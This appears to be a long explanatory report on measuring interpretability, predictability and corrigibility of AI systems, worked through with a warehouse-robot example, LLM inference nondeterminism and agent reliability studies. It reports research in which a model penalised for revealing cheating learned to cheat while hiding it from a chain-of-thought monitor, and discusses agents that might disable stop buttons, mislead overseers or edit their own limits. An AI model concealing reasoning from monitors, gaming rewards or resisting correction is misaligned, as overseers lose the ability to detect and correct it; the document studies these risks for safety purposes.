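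Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model as a monitor to detect another's cheating on programming tasks. Monitoring worked better when it included the other model's reasoning than when it covered only its actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned that written reasoning could also become less reliable without such a penalty, for example if developers move to models that reason in internal numbers instead of text.

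Researchers can check a model's written explanations by comparing them with its internals. *NeuroFaith* (2025) extracts the concepts that an explanation mentions and tests whether each was important inside the model. The score is the fraction that were, so an explanation that names three concepts, two of them important, scores 2/3. The score doesn't account for anything the explanation leaves out, so if a model had two reasons for an answer, an explanation that mentioned only the harmless one would score 1. The experiment with hints detected this kind of omission, so a tester would want to use both methods.

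Written reasoning is therefore much better evidence of a problem than of its absence. An operator should take it seriously when the reasoning mentions a problem, but she can't conclude from reasoning that mentions none that nothing else influenced the model's output. Engineers also have to measure the rate of omissions again for each new version, because it depends on training.

### Representations that only a machine can read

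Researchers disagree about whether a representation that only another machine can read is interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms "to a human", which excludes such representations, whereas the working definition includes them because it mentions automatic tools.

There is a practical reason to include them. The robot selects an action ten times a second, too fast for a person to read the reasons for each choice as it is made, but a monitoring program could keep up. If a probe reliably shows when the network has detected a person ahead, the program can brake the robot whenever the network still selects "continue". The activations are then useful for safety even though nobody in the warehouse could understand them.

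The objection, as with the file of weights, is that for almost anything there is some machine that can read it. A copy of the robot's network can use the original's activations, but it would be odd to call the original interpretable for that reason. If the monitoring program is itself a large network, the engineer now has two systems she can't read.

Machine reading seems worth counting, but only if it is reported separately, for a named tool and task. The engineer can't check the tool's reasoning, but she can test the tool on networks with planted faults. A buyer can use a result such as "The monitor detected 46 of 50 planted faults and raised two false alarms in 1,000 sound cases." Adding that result to the shift leaders' simulatability score would hide how well the tool and the shift leaders each did.

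### Readable models or explained ones

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that engineers should avoid much of this difficulty by using models that people can read. She thinks that trying to explain opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause great harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, goes further and doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model. It recommends always trying to build a readable model that is as accurate as the opaque one, and says that most people never try.

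The robot's maker could keep the network and supply a 12-rule summary of it. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026), which studied programs that grade essays, recommends checking how well such a summary reproduces the original before drawing conclusions from it. A summary that agrees with the network on 94% of choices would still get 2,160 of the robot's 36,000 choices wrong every hour. These probably include the detours around foil-wrapped pallets, because no simple rule accounts for them, in which case the summary would fail where people most want an explanation. If the summary agreed with the network every time, the maker could use it in place of the network.

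One reason to explain complex models is that nobody has a readable set of rules that can write a computer program or summarise a contract as a large language model can, so anyone who wants those abilities has to use an opaque model. Lipton adds that simple kinds of model are not always readable, since a very long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact network. The experiments with apartment prices are also a reason for caution about readable models, because people who saw the model's calculation were sometimes worse at noticing its mistakes.

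Much of the disagreement is about whether a readable model of similar accuracy exists, and an engineer can investigate this for a particular machine. She can run the rule table and the network on the same 1,000 recorded situations and compare their dangerous errors. If the table makes no more of them than the network does, using the network to choose among four actions is hard to justify. Recognising people in the scanner readings is harder, and the maker may have no readable alternative for that task. The engineer would then need probes and interventions to find out what the trained detector classifies as a person.

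## Measuring predictability

Under the working definition, a machine is predictable if people can say in advance what it will do, even if nobody can read the network inside it. Engineers also call a machine predictable when it is deterministic, repeatable, or unsurprising to the people around it, and each of these meanings needs a different test.

| Property | What it means | How to test it on the robot |
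|---|---|---|
| Determinism | State and input together allow only one next state and output | Replay a saved state and the same scanner readings, and look for random choices in the program |
| Repeatability | The same task under the same stated conditions gives the same result | Send the robot down the same aisle with the same crate 20 times |
| Forecastability | A named observer can say beforehand what the machine will do | Collect forecasts before each run and score them |
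| Absence of surprise | Users rarely see the machine do something they didn't expect | Count sudden braking and reports from drivers |

The network version of the warehouse robot is deterministic because its weights are frozen. But if it makes the same delivery 20 times, it may stop on only six trips, because people are walking in different places each time. A driver who has watched it for months might forecast most of those stops. Another driver, who brakes whenever she sees the robot, is never surprised by it but can't forecast when it will stop.

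Dolgov, Kaltenbach and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Human Performance in the Field*, describe a model of trust that distinguishes an operator's prediction, her confidence in it, and its accuracy. Surprise depends on both confidence and accuracy. Suppose two operators each predict a robot's behavior correctly 80% of the time, but one feels 80% sure and the other feels certain. The second is in more danger because she has stopped watching for the 20% of cases she gets wrong. A tester should therefore ask operators how sure they are as well as what they expect.

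Specialists also differ on whether predictability belongs to the machine or to the person forecasting it. *Predictability*, by Hacker, Hansen and colleagues, concerns the atmosphere and treats predictability as intrinsic to a system and separate from the predictability of any model of that system. The ISO/IEC definition refers instead to the assumptions that stakeholders can make. Both views lead to usable measures, but they measure different things.

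### Deterministic machines that nobody can forecast

One version of the robot's rule table picks the left or right side aisle at random. Its program would probably do this with a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates a random-looking sequence from a starting number called a seed. The seed fixes every turn in advance, so the robot is deterministic. An engineer who has the seed can forecast every turn, but a driver without it can only guess and will be right about half the time.

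A machine can be unpredictable to one person because they lack a fact that someone else knows, but in a chaotic system nobody can know the state precisely enough to predict far ahead. Suppose an engineer simulates a robot in a busy aisle, where the robot and all the pedestrians follow fixed rules with no randomness. The engineer runs the simulation twice, starting the robot 1 mm further forward the second time. A pedestrian who passed in front of the robot in the first run now passes behind it, other pedestrians adjust to her, and soon the two runs look very different.

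While such an error is small, it grows on average by a constant factor each second. If the error in the known state is δ and the growth rate is λ, the error after t seconds is δe^(λt). A forecast remains useful until this reaches the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, Δ:

δe^(λt) = Δ, so t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

With λ = 0.5 per second, the error grows by about 65% each second. If the engineer knows the robot's position to within 1 mm and can tolerate an error of 1 m, the horizon is 2 × ln(1,000), or about 14 seconds. A sensor ten times as precise adds only 2 × ln(10), or about 4.6 seconds. To double the horizon, the engineer would have to know the position to within a thousandth of a millimetre.

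The maker would do better to reduce the growth rate λ, since halving it doubles the prediction horizon. She might do this by having the robot wait at marked crossing points, which would remove small differences in arrival time.

The formula is an approximation, because the growth rate varies from moment to moment and the error can't keep growing once it is as large as the aisle. It also assumes that the forecaster's model is perfect. Kleeman, in *Predictability variation*, names an inaccurate model as a separate source of uncertainty, alongside inaccurate initial or boundary conditions. Suppose the engineer's model of the aisle is slightly wrong and adds 1 mm of error every second, which then grows like the rest. The total error reaches 1 m when

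t = (1/λ) ln((Δ + m/λ)/(δ + m/λ))

where m is the error that the model adds per second. With the same numbers as before, the horizon falls to 11.6 seconds, and even a perfect sensor would extend it only to 12.4. It may be hard to tell which source of error to fix, since Hacker and colleagues argue that the two may never be completely separable.

Some predictions remain possible beyond the horizon. The United States National Research Council's *Predictability Science* (2002) describes "predictability of the second kind", which comes from the boundary conditions and does not depend on the exact starting state. A manager who knows the layout of the aisles, the robot's top speed and the number of orders could predict fairly accurately how many crates it will deliver by noon tomorrow, even though no one can say where it will be at 10:40.

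### What the theory of computation rules out

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D would then run forever if H's output is "stops", and stop if H's output is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and can't exist.

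Henry Rice extended this result in 1953 to every question about what a program computes, except those with the same answer for all programs. An engineer might want a tool that determines whether any given controller ever outputs "continue" when its readings show a person within 1.5 metres. Rice's theorem implies that no tool can answer this correctly for every program.

These theorems rule out only a general method for all programs with unlimited memory, so they are less of an obstacle for real machines. An engineer can answer the question for the robot's rule table by reading its 12 rules. The robot's network performs a fixed number of multiplications for each choice, so it always finishes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that networks of this kind have no loops or recursion and so are not Turing-complete, which means they can't carry out every possible computation.

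Any machine with a finite memory is also predictable in principle. With n bits of memory, it has at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without new input, it must return to an earlier state, and if it is deterministic, it will then repeat itself forever. But 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In practice, engineers run out of time to check a machine's states long before they reach the limits that Turing and Rice proved.

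Time limits make some questions easy to answer again. To find out whether a program finishes within 1,000 steps on a given input, an engineer can run it for 1,000 steps. The robot's maker could add a timer that applies the brakes if the controller has not chosen an action within a tenth of a second, and nobody would then need to prove that the controller always finishes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of an AI planner that enters an infinite loop and demands more and more resources, but they note that limiting its computation would also limit the tasks it can do.

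An AI agent that can write and run programs is harder to analyse, because predicting what it will eventually do can require predicting what any program it might write will do. An operator who limits it to 200 actions knows that it will stop, but not what it will have done by then.

### How much the timing varies

Engineers who build real-time systems, in which a late result counts as a failure, have a measure of predictability that needs no forecaster. Grund, Reineke and Wilhelm (2011), in *A Template for Predictability Definitions with Supporting Evidence*, propose that a definition should specify the property to predict, the sources of uncertainty, and a measure of quality. For a program's execution time, when the uncertainty is about the initial state of the hardware, their measure is

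timing predictability = shortest time / longest time

with the same input in both cases. If the input can vary too, the program's score is the lowest ratio for any input. Suppose the robot's program takes between 40 and 100 microseconds to process one particular scan, depending on what earlier calculations left in the processor's fast memory, or cache. Its timing predictability is 40/100, or 0.4. A score of 1 would mean that the initial state made no difference.

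This ratio reflects variation that a forecast score can miss. If the program takes 40 microseconds in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and 100 microseconds in the remaining run, an engineer who always forecasts 40 is almost always right. The ratio is still 0.4 because it depends only on the shortest and longest times. The longest time matters because a system that must never be late has to allow for it. The ratio stays the same even if an engineer who knows the cache's contents can forecast every run exactly.

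The ratio leaves out speed, so a processor that always takes one second scores 1. The robot chooses an action ten times a second, so a difference of 60 microseconds hardly matters. If the program took 40 to 100 milliseconds instead, the ratio would be the same, but the slowest runs would leave no time for anything else before the next choice.

The true extremes are usually unknown. Every time a tester measures lies at or between them, so the ratio of her shortest time to her longest is either exactly right or too high. If a mathematical analysis of the program and processor guarantees a time between 35 and 140 microseconds, the true ratio is at least 35/140, or 0.25. Together with her measurements, this puts the true ratio between 0.25 and 0.4.

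Testing a program in what looks like the worst case may not find its longest running time. Jian-Jia Chen's slides *Timing Predictability and How to Achieve It*, which originated with Reineke, describe timing anomalies, in which a program finishes sooner after a cache miss than after a cache hit, even though the miss itself is slower. The delay changes the order of later steps, and the new order can be faster.

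Jian-Jia Chen also cites measurements in which a program ran up to 14 times slower because programs on neighbouring processor cores shared its memory. Counting that interference as a source of uncertainty would make the ratio about 0.07, even for an otherwise perfectly regular program. Designers can raise the ratio by giving each program its own share of memory or its own time slots, though this may reduce average speed.

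### Scoring forecasts of the robot

When a machine's network learned its behaviour from examples, engineers usually have no analysis that guarantees limits on what it will do, but they can still test whether people forecast it well. They first decide what people must forecast, who those people are, and what information they have. For example, they might show a forklift driver what she would see from her cab and ask, "Will the robot be standing still two seconds from now?" Unlike the reader in a simulatability test, the driver has only that view and her experience of the robot.

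The driver gives a probability for each case before she sees what happens, and the engineer records it at once. Otherwise the driver may later remember having been more certain than she was. The engineer then calculates the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no event it is the mean of

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

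The score gives the driver no reason to exaggerate. If she thinks the probability of a stop is p but states f, she expects a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is lowest when f = p, so she does best by stating what she believes. The term p(1 − p) is uncertainty that she can't remove by changing her forecast.

Suppose she watches 200 recordings, and in 40 of them the robot is standing still two seconds after her forecast. For simplicity, she uses only three probabilities. The table shows how often the robot stopped after she gave each one, in the current warehouse layout and in another 200 recordings made after the company moves the shelves.

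| Driver's forecast | Present layout: stops / recordings | New layout: stops / recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 / 140 | 16 / 130 |
| 30% | 9 / 30 | 12 / 30 |
| 90% | 27 / 30 | 24 / 40 |
| Brier score | 0.065 | 0.177 |
| Score from the base rate alone | 0.160 | 0.192 |
| Improvement on the base rate | 60% | 8% |

The base rate is the overall frequency of the event. Someone who gave a 20% chance of a stop every time in the present layout would score 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 without watching the robot. The driver's improvement over that score is 1 − 0.065/0.160, or about 60%.

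In the new layout, the driver's forecasts are barely better than the base rate. When she gave a stop only a 5% chance, the robot stopped 12% of the time. The network is unchanged and still deterministic, but her experience no longer applies. A contract that included only the first result would mislead anyone who planned to rearrange the shelves. The engineer should repeat the test under each likely change, including the arrival of new drivers.

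The base rate is also an easy baseline to beat, because a stationary robot will often still be stationary two seconds later. Suppose the robot was stationary at the moment of the forecast in 36 of the 200 recordings in the present layout, and was still stationary two seconds later in 28 of those. It was moving in the other 164, and had stopped two seconds later in 12 of them. Someone who forecast only from those two frequencies would score 0.087. The driver improves on that by 25%, which is a fairer estimate of what she knows about the robot beyond whether it is currently moving.

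Brier scores are of little use for rare dangers. If the robot fails to stop for a person once in 1,000 encounters, a driver who always predicts it will stop gets a nearly perfect score of 0.001, although she misses every failure. Engineers should count these failures separately and, if there are none in n encounters, use the 3/n bound to show how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

### Why language models vary on identical inputs

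A language model gives different answers to the same question partly because its developers want it to. The network produces a probability for each possible next token, and the surrounding program usually picks a token at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

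In practice the answers still vary. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model does billions of such additions for every token, and if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

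The order of the additions changes mainly because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The AI company Thinking Machines showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The server is deterministic because the same batch always gives the same results. But a user doesn't know how many other people are using the server, so she sees the model's output vary without knowing why.

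Thinking Machines gave a large language model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers changed the software to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

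One changed token can affect every token after it, because the model uses its own earlier output as input. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in varying batches. Typically the two outputs agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they had almost nothing in common. As in chaotic systems, a tiny difference can have large effects, although here it has no visible effect until it changes a token.

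The differences can affect test results. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. The competition has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers have a large effect. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero on the competition and 0.12 points on the larger set.

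Engineers can remove this variation completely if they fix enough of the conditions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports results identical to the last bit, even on different chips of the same model, when the inputs, software, number format and division of work between chips are also the same. *BlockLock* (2026) likewise guarantees identical output for a stated deployment, which includes the hardware, software and numerical precision. A requirement should also state its conditions, because "gives the same output for the same input" can't be tested until someone lists what else has to stay the same.

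Getting identical results from different equipment is harder. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) notes that two implementations can each be deterministic and still produce different results from each other. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of chip, but only for the model's linear layers, which are one part of the calculation.

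Software that advertises a deterministic mode may also give inconsistent results. *Vosti* (2026) tested two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, each in two deterministic configurations. With one small model, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. In the fourth, the scores from processing a text all at once matched those from generating it token by token in only 3 of 384 comparisons. The test is strict because it compares the raw scores for every possible token, and a difference in scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged. An engineer whose audit depends on exact replay should still run such a test on her own model and configuration.

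Determinism also slows models down. In the Thinking Machines experiment, a batch of 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the improved deterministic software and 26 without it. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, the whole group slowed from 931 tokens a second to about 415. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites another test in which speed fell by up to 52%. Gond and colleagues propose generating text the fast way, checking it in blocks of fixed size, and redoing only the part after a mismatch. More than half of their requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need determinism can skip the check.

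An engineer who wants to replay an incident has good reason to make a system always give the same answer to the same question. This helps a forecaster much less, because she can't work out the answer to a new question from the repeated answer to an old one.

### Repeated runs of AI agents

The behavior of AI agents has more opportunities to vary because each action changes what the agent receives next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates three kinds of consistency: whether an agent succeeds on every attempt at a task, whether it takes similar steps each time, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. An auditor may care about the steps even when every attempt succeeds, because a new sequence of actions can fail in new ways.

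The measured variation differs greatly between agents and tasks. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 programming tasks changed between pass and fail when the researchers ran the same model twice at temperature 0. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) had an agent repeat an office task across several business applications, starting each time from an identical copy of the system. The agent's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679, and the researchers attribute such gaps to small early differences that compound over a long task.

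Newer systems can be much more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. In the standard setup, the model completed 42 tasks every time and two tasks four times, and it never completed the other six. Because the successes and most of the failures repeated, an operator could have predicted nearly all the later results from the first run.

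Average scores can hide this kind of variation. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks with several models and found that the share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet. The average scores barely moved, because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. In a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet succeeded at least once on 24 but every time on only 12. Estimates of the variation are also unsteady. Only 25% of the 87 tasks varied, even though the 50 tasks came from the same set and the configuration was the same.

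A tester needs repeated runs to tell whether a new version is better. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of 500 programming tasks that found it takes about nine runs to detect an improvement of 2 percentage points and about 36 to detect an improvement of 1. Detecting half the improvement takes four times as many runs because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

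### Forecasting success on a single task

An operator often cares more about whether an agent will succeed at its task than about its exact words. Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues centred a research programme on this in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They define the predictability of AI by how well people can anticipate "validity indicators", which are measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. For systems meant to produce something new, they argue, predicting these indicators makes more sense than predicting the full course of behaviour.

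They also point out that two systems with the same average performance can differ in predictability. Suppose two programs each read 80% of the labels in the warehouse correctly. One fails on every handwritten label and no others, while the other fails on one label in five with no visible pattern. The first is much more useful, because staff can read the handwritten labels themselves.

An assessor is a separate model that estimates the probability that a system will succeed at a task before the system attempts it. Developers train the assessor on records of which tasks the system succeeded at in the past. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated questions on 18 scales that measure demands such as knowledge or reasoning. They used these ratings to predict the success of 15 language models on individual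 questions from 63 tasks. The predictions were better than those of assessors that worked directly from the text of the questions, especially on kinds of task absent from the training data.

To judge whether an assessor is good enough, an operator also needs to know how far it improves on the base rate. Suppose that an agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks, and that an assessor correctly gives half of them a 95% chance of success and the other half a 65% chance. The assessor predicts success for every task, so it is right 80% of the time, the same as someone who always guesses "success". Its Brier score is 0.1375, only 14% better than the 0.16 from forecasting the base rate of 80% for every task. But if the operator gives the agent only the tasks in the better half, the agent's failure rate falls from 20% to 5%. A modest improvement in the score can be valuable when somebody can act on the forecasts.

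Variation between runs limits how accurately any assessor can forecast. If an agent succeeds at a task on half of its attempts, and nobody can predict which ones, the best possible forecast is 50% and the best expected Brier score for that task is 0.25. An operator who gets poor forecasts should check how much results vary between runs before blaming the assessor.

People's sense of difficulty is a less reliable guide. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues estimated how hard a set of tasks was for people, then tested several families of language models on them. The models generally did worse on harder tasks, but even the large ones made mistakes on some easy ones. The researchers found no level of difficulty at which a user could safely assume the answers were right. The newest models in the study are now several generations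 old, so the error rates have probably changed, but a tester can run the same comparison on a current model.

### Machines that are better than their forecasters

A common objection is that a very capable machine must be partly unpredictable. If a chess player could always predict a stronger program's moves, she could play them herself and be just as strong. Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that people can't consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than they are, even if they know its goals.

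The argument is right about unaided forecasts of single moves, but people with tools can do better. An engineer can predict every move of a deterministic chess program by running a copy, as with the robot's frozen network. This doesn't work if the copy is too slow or if she doesn't know what input the original will receive, and she usually doesn't know this for an agent that works on the open internet.

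More importantly, most users don't need to predict a machine's every move. Someone who can't guess any of a strong chess program's moves can still confidently predict that they will all be legal and that the program will beat her. Likewise, if the warehouse robot gets a route planner that finds better routes than any driver could, the drivers may not know which aisle it will use next. But if a separate speed limiter holds it to 1.5 metres per second, they know it will travel no more than 3 metres in the next two seconds.

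These two kinds of prediction depend on different evidence. A forecast that the chess program will win relies on knowing what the program aims at and on having seen it win. If its developers had accidentally trained it to prolong games, its skill would make the forecast worse. A forecast based on the speed limiter can be made without knowing the planner's goals, as long as nothing the planner does can change the limiter. An engineer can check this by inspection if the limiter is wired into the motor. If the limit is a line in a settings file that an AI agent can edit, she has to predict the agent's behaviour before she can rely on the limit.

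## Measuring corrigibility

Two different things can prevent people from correcting a machine. The correction may fail, as when the stop circuit has a loose wire or a retrained network still makes the old mistake. Or the machine may act against the correction, for example by disabling its stop button or misleading the person who would press it.

Engineers have long dealt with corrections that fail, but machines that resist correction are a newer concern. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues described the AI systems of their day as correctable because programmers who found a bug could stop the system and modify it. They expected problems only from systems with enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code. The warehouse robot has no such options, so its maker can concentrate on whether corrections work. The maker of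 an AI agent that can edit files and start other programs also has to test whether the agent resists them.

### Rating an emergency stop

Machine safety standards rate a stop by how it removes power and by how reliably it works. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has braked under control, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brakes under control but leaves the power on. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1. Category 1 may suit the warehouse robot better, because a sudden loss of power could throw a tall stack of crates into the aisle.

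ISO 13850 also requires an emergency stop to be available at all times and to override every other function. The machine has to stay still until somebody resets the button by hand, and the reset alone must not start it again. The standard treats the emergency stop as a backup to other protection, so a good button doesn't make up for a robot's failure to detect people.

ISO 13849-1 sets five performance levels for reliability, based on the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, which here means one that prevents the stop from working.

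| Performance level | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |

An emergency stop needs at least level c. Nobody can demonstrate that by testing the finished robot, since the 3/n rule would require a million hours without a failure, or about 114 years. Engineers instead calculate the level from failure data for the components and from the structure of the circuit, including whether it has two independent channels and whether it detects its own faults. Suppose the button's manufacturer states that 10% of its buttons fail dangerously within 100,000 presses, a figure called B10D. The standard converts this into a mean time to dangerous failure:

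mean time = B10D / (0.1 × presses per year)

At 500 presses a year this is 2,000 years for the button alone. The relays and brakes need their own figures.

A stop circuit can fail months before anyone presses the button and finds out, so frequent testing makes it less likely to be broken when someone needs it. If dangerous failures occur at a rate of λ per hour and staff test the button every T hours, the circuit is broken for roughly λT/2 of the time. At three failures per million hours, that is 1.3% of the time with a yearly test and 0.004% with a daily one.

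The performance level covers the path from the button to the brakes, but not whether a worker can reach the button or notices the danger in time. The method also depends on components whose failures engineers understand. If the maker routed the stop signal through the robot's neural network, engineers would have no comparable failure data for its 200,000 weights.

### Taking control of a running system

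Besides stopping the robot, a supervisor may want to steer it out of a blocked aisle, which requires taking control of it first. ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023), defines terms for these interventions. The definitions here follow its 2023 draft.

In this specification, a controller is an authorised person or other external agent that exercises control. (Elsewhere in this example, the word means the part of the robot that chooses actions.) Control points are the parts of a system's interface where someone can exercise control, such as the robot's stop button and radio receiver. A person engages control by taking over a set of control points and disengages it by releasing them. A transfer of control changes who is in charge, but doesn't itself make the system do anything.

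The draft defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state, including an uncertain one, is unsafe. If the supervisor's screen freezes and she can't tell whether the robot is moving, she should treat its state as unsafe, even if the robot turns out to be parked. A stationary robot can also be in an unsafe state, for example if it has stopped in front of a fire door.

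Transfers can go wrong even when every control point works. Suppose the supervisor requests control, the robot's network releases the motors immediately, and her console takes another 0.8 seconds to confirm that she is in charge. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot could roll 1.2 metres uncontrolled. ISO/IEC notes that there can be uncertainty on both sides during a transfer, and recommends careful design to reduce it. The robot's maker could have the network keep control until the console confirms, or have the robot brake during the transfer.

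The specification divides verification into functional and non-functional testing of controllability, and adds validation, which can be retrospective. For the robot, an engineer might start the functional tests by listing five states: parked, driving, loading a new program, stopped by the button, and under remote control. With three control points (the button, the radio stop and remote steering), she has 15 combinations to test, and she writes down the correct next state for each before testing any of them. In some combinations, nothing should happen. For example, remote steering must not move a robot that a worker has stopped with the button.

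Non-functional tests could then measure how long each transfer takes, including when other radio traffic is heavy or the link drops halfway through. For a retrospective validation, she could review every real intervention from the last six months and ask the supervisors whether they got the result they wanted.

### From a noticed fault to a lasting fix

A correction succeeds only if several things happen in order. Suppose the warehouse has these figures for the robot's faults.

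| Step | Probability, if all earlier steps succeeded |
|---|---|
| Somebody notices the fault | 0.90 |
| The operator acts in time | 0.95 |
| The machine accepts the command | 0.99 |
| The fix holds and causes no new faults | 0.80 |

The probability that the whole correction succeeds is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.68. A report that covers only the stop button would give 0.99.

The multiplication is right only if each figure is a conditional probability, measured on the faults that got through the earlier steps. If the engineer measured each rate separately over all faults, the result could be between 0.64 and 0.80. It is 0.64 if no fault is affected by more than one of the four kinds of failure, because then 10% + 5% + 1% + 20% = 36% of corrections fail. It is 0.80 if the maker couldn't have fixed any of the faults that fail at an earlier step.

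The figures also need to come from realistic conditions. The robot might accept 99% of commands on a test track but fewer in a crowded aisle where the radio link is poor, and the commands given there matter most.

The noticing rate is especially hard to measure because faults that nobody notices don't appear in the fault reports. If the engineer plants 50 faults and staff report 45, the estimated rate is 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.96. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

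Improving the command link from 0.99 to 1 would raise the overall figure only from 0.677 to 0.684, whereas improving the fixes from 0.80 to 0.90 would raise it to 0.76. The button still needs attention because a failed stop can injure someone, while a failed fix may only mean another week of unnecessary detours around foil. The engineer should report the chance of stopping in time, which is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 or about 0.85, separately from the chance of a lasting repair.

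### Whether fixes to trained systems last

The 0.80 for lasting fixes is an invented figure, and the real one depends heavily on the kind of machine. Researchers can't check a fix to a trained system by reading it, as they can with a rule table, so they have to test whether it lasts.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from model editing, in which researchers change a language model's answer to a particular question without retraining the whole model. Earlier studies reported success rates close to 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods under more realistic conditions. They built a set of 19,249 questions from three existing collections, edited models to correct their wrong answers, and asked the questions again. On one model, Llama-2-7b-chat, the methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, whereas the usual tests would have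 given about 96%.

Most of the difference came from the way researchers had tested the edits. In the usual tests, the testing program gave the model the correct token after each one it produced, so an early mistake couldn't affect the rest of the answer. The program also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let the models finish by themselves, many gave the right answer and then spoiled it. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model repeated Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name over and over. Another wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd".

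Cutting answers to the correct length raised scores very substantially. On the model Llama-3-8b, a method based on ordinary further training scored 100% when the program cut the answers and 20% when it didn't. With task instructions in the prompt, which helped the model stop, the method scored 75% with cutting and 53% without.

When the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another, as an operator correcting faults over several months would, the average success rate across methods and models fell to 9.3%. With the most successful method, the models still gave the corrected answer about 40% of the time, but they kept only 0.4% to 20% of their answers to unrelated questions. Another method, which stores its edits outside the original weights, preserved all the unrelated answers, but only about 2% of its corrections worked. In a smaller experiment with five batches of 20 edits, each new batch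 undid some of the earlier corrections.

These models have seven or eight billion weights and are several generations old, so newer methods and models may do better. But the same testing mistake could easily happen with other machines. Suppose the robot's maker checks a retrained network by replaying recorded scanner readings and comparing each choice with the right one. This tests each choice as if the robot had done everything right up to that point. In a real aisle, a slightly late turn changes the next readings, and the errors can add up. The maker should also drive the corrected robot through the situation, and repeat the tests for all earlier fixes with each new version.

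Fixing a general tendency by further training has had more success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop fixes for ten faults in language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, applied each one to a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and tried to improve the model's scores on three to five safety tests. They never saw the questions in those tests, and the researchers hid one further test from them entirely.

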